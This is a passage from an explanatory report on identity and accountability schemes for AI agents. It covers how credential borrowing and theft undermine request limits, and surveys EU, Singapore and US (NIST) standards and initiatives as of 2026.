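If a credential allows three requests worth €2 each, borrowing it is worth €6, and nobody will pay €10 for it. If each request is worth €5, the credential is worth €15, and the limit starts to fail because borrowing at €10 is profitable. Chan and colleagues think people may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation, which would raise the price of borrowing. Even so, identity checks should work better against junk bug reports than against false benefit claims, which can be worth hundreds of euros each.

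An attacker could also steal an ID instead of paying for one. If the attacker's agent then used it to send spam, investigators might accuse the ID's innocent user, who could lack the expertise to show what had gone wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore think an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

### Official standards in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to let people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. As Chan and colleagues note, people may still not know which system it is. This duty is also owed to people, so it doesn't require an agent to identify itself to a website that no person is watching.

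The Act also provides for a register of high-risk AI systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that this register does not control what a system does once it is running, and that most agents probably fall outside the high-risk categories. An ordinary shopping agent, for example, would not be on it. The register lists systems rather than the millions of separate sessions that Chan and colleagues would identify.

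Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is voluntary guidance. Ruan considers existing frameworks, including Singapore's, broadly adequate for agents that work inside a company under central control. They are less suited to agents that find and deal with one another on the open internet, partly because some of their provisions assume a single jurisdiction or a fixed human principal.

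In the United States, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). On 5 February, it had released a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposes a demonstration of how organisations could identify their own agents and control what they may do. This would produce a practical guide based on commercially available technology, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. The project does not aim to identify agents from untrusted outside sources, which are the ones that cause problems for marketplaces, courts and volunteer projects.

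The draft received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk on NIST's next steps. By the time of the talk, on 10 November, NIST had also published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in its series on agents' identities. None of these documents requires a private company to identify its agents. Senator Warner's bill would require some providers to register, but Congress has not passed it.

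Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).
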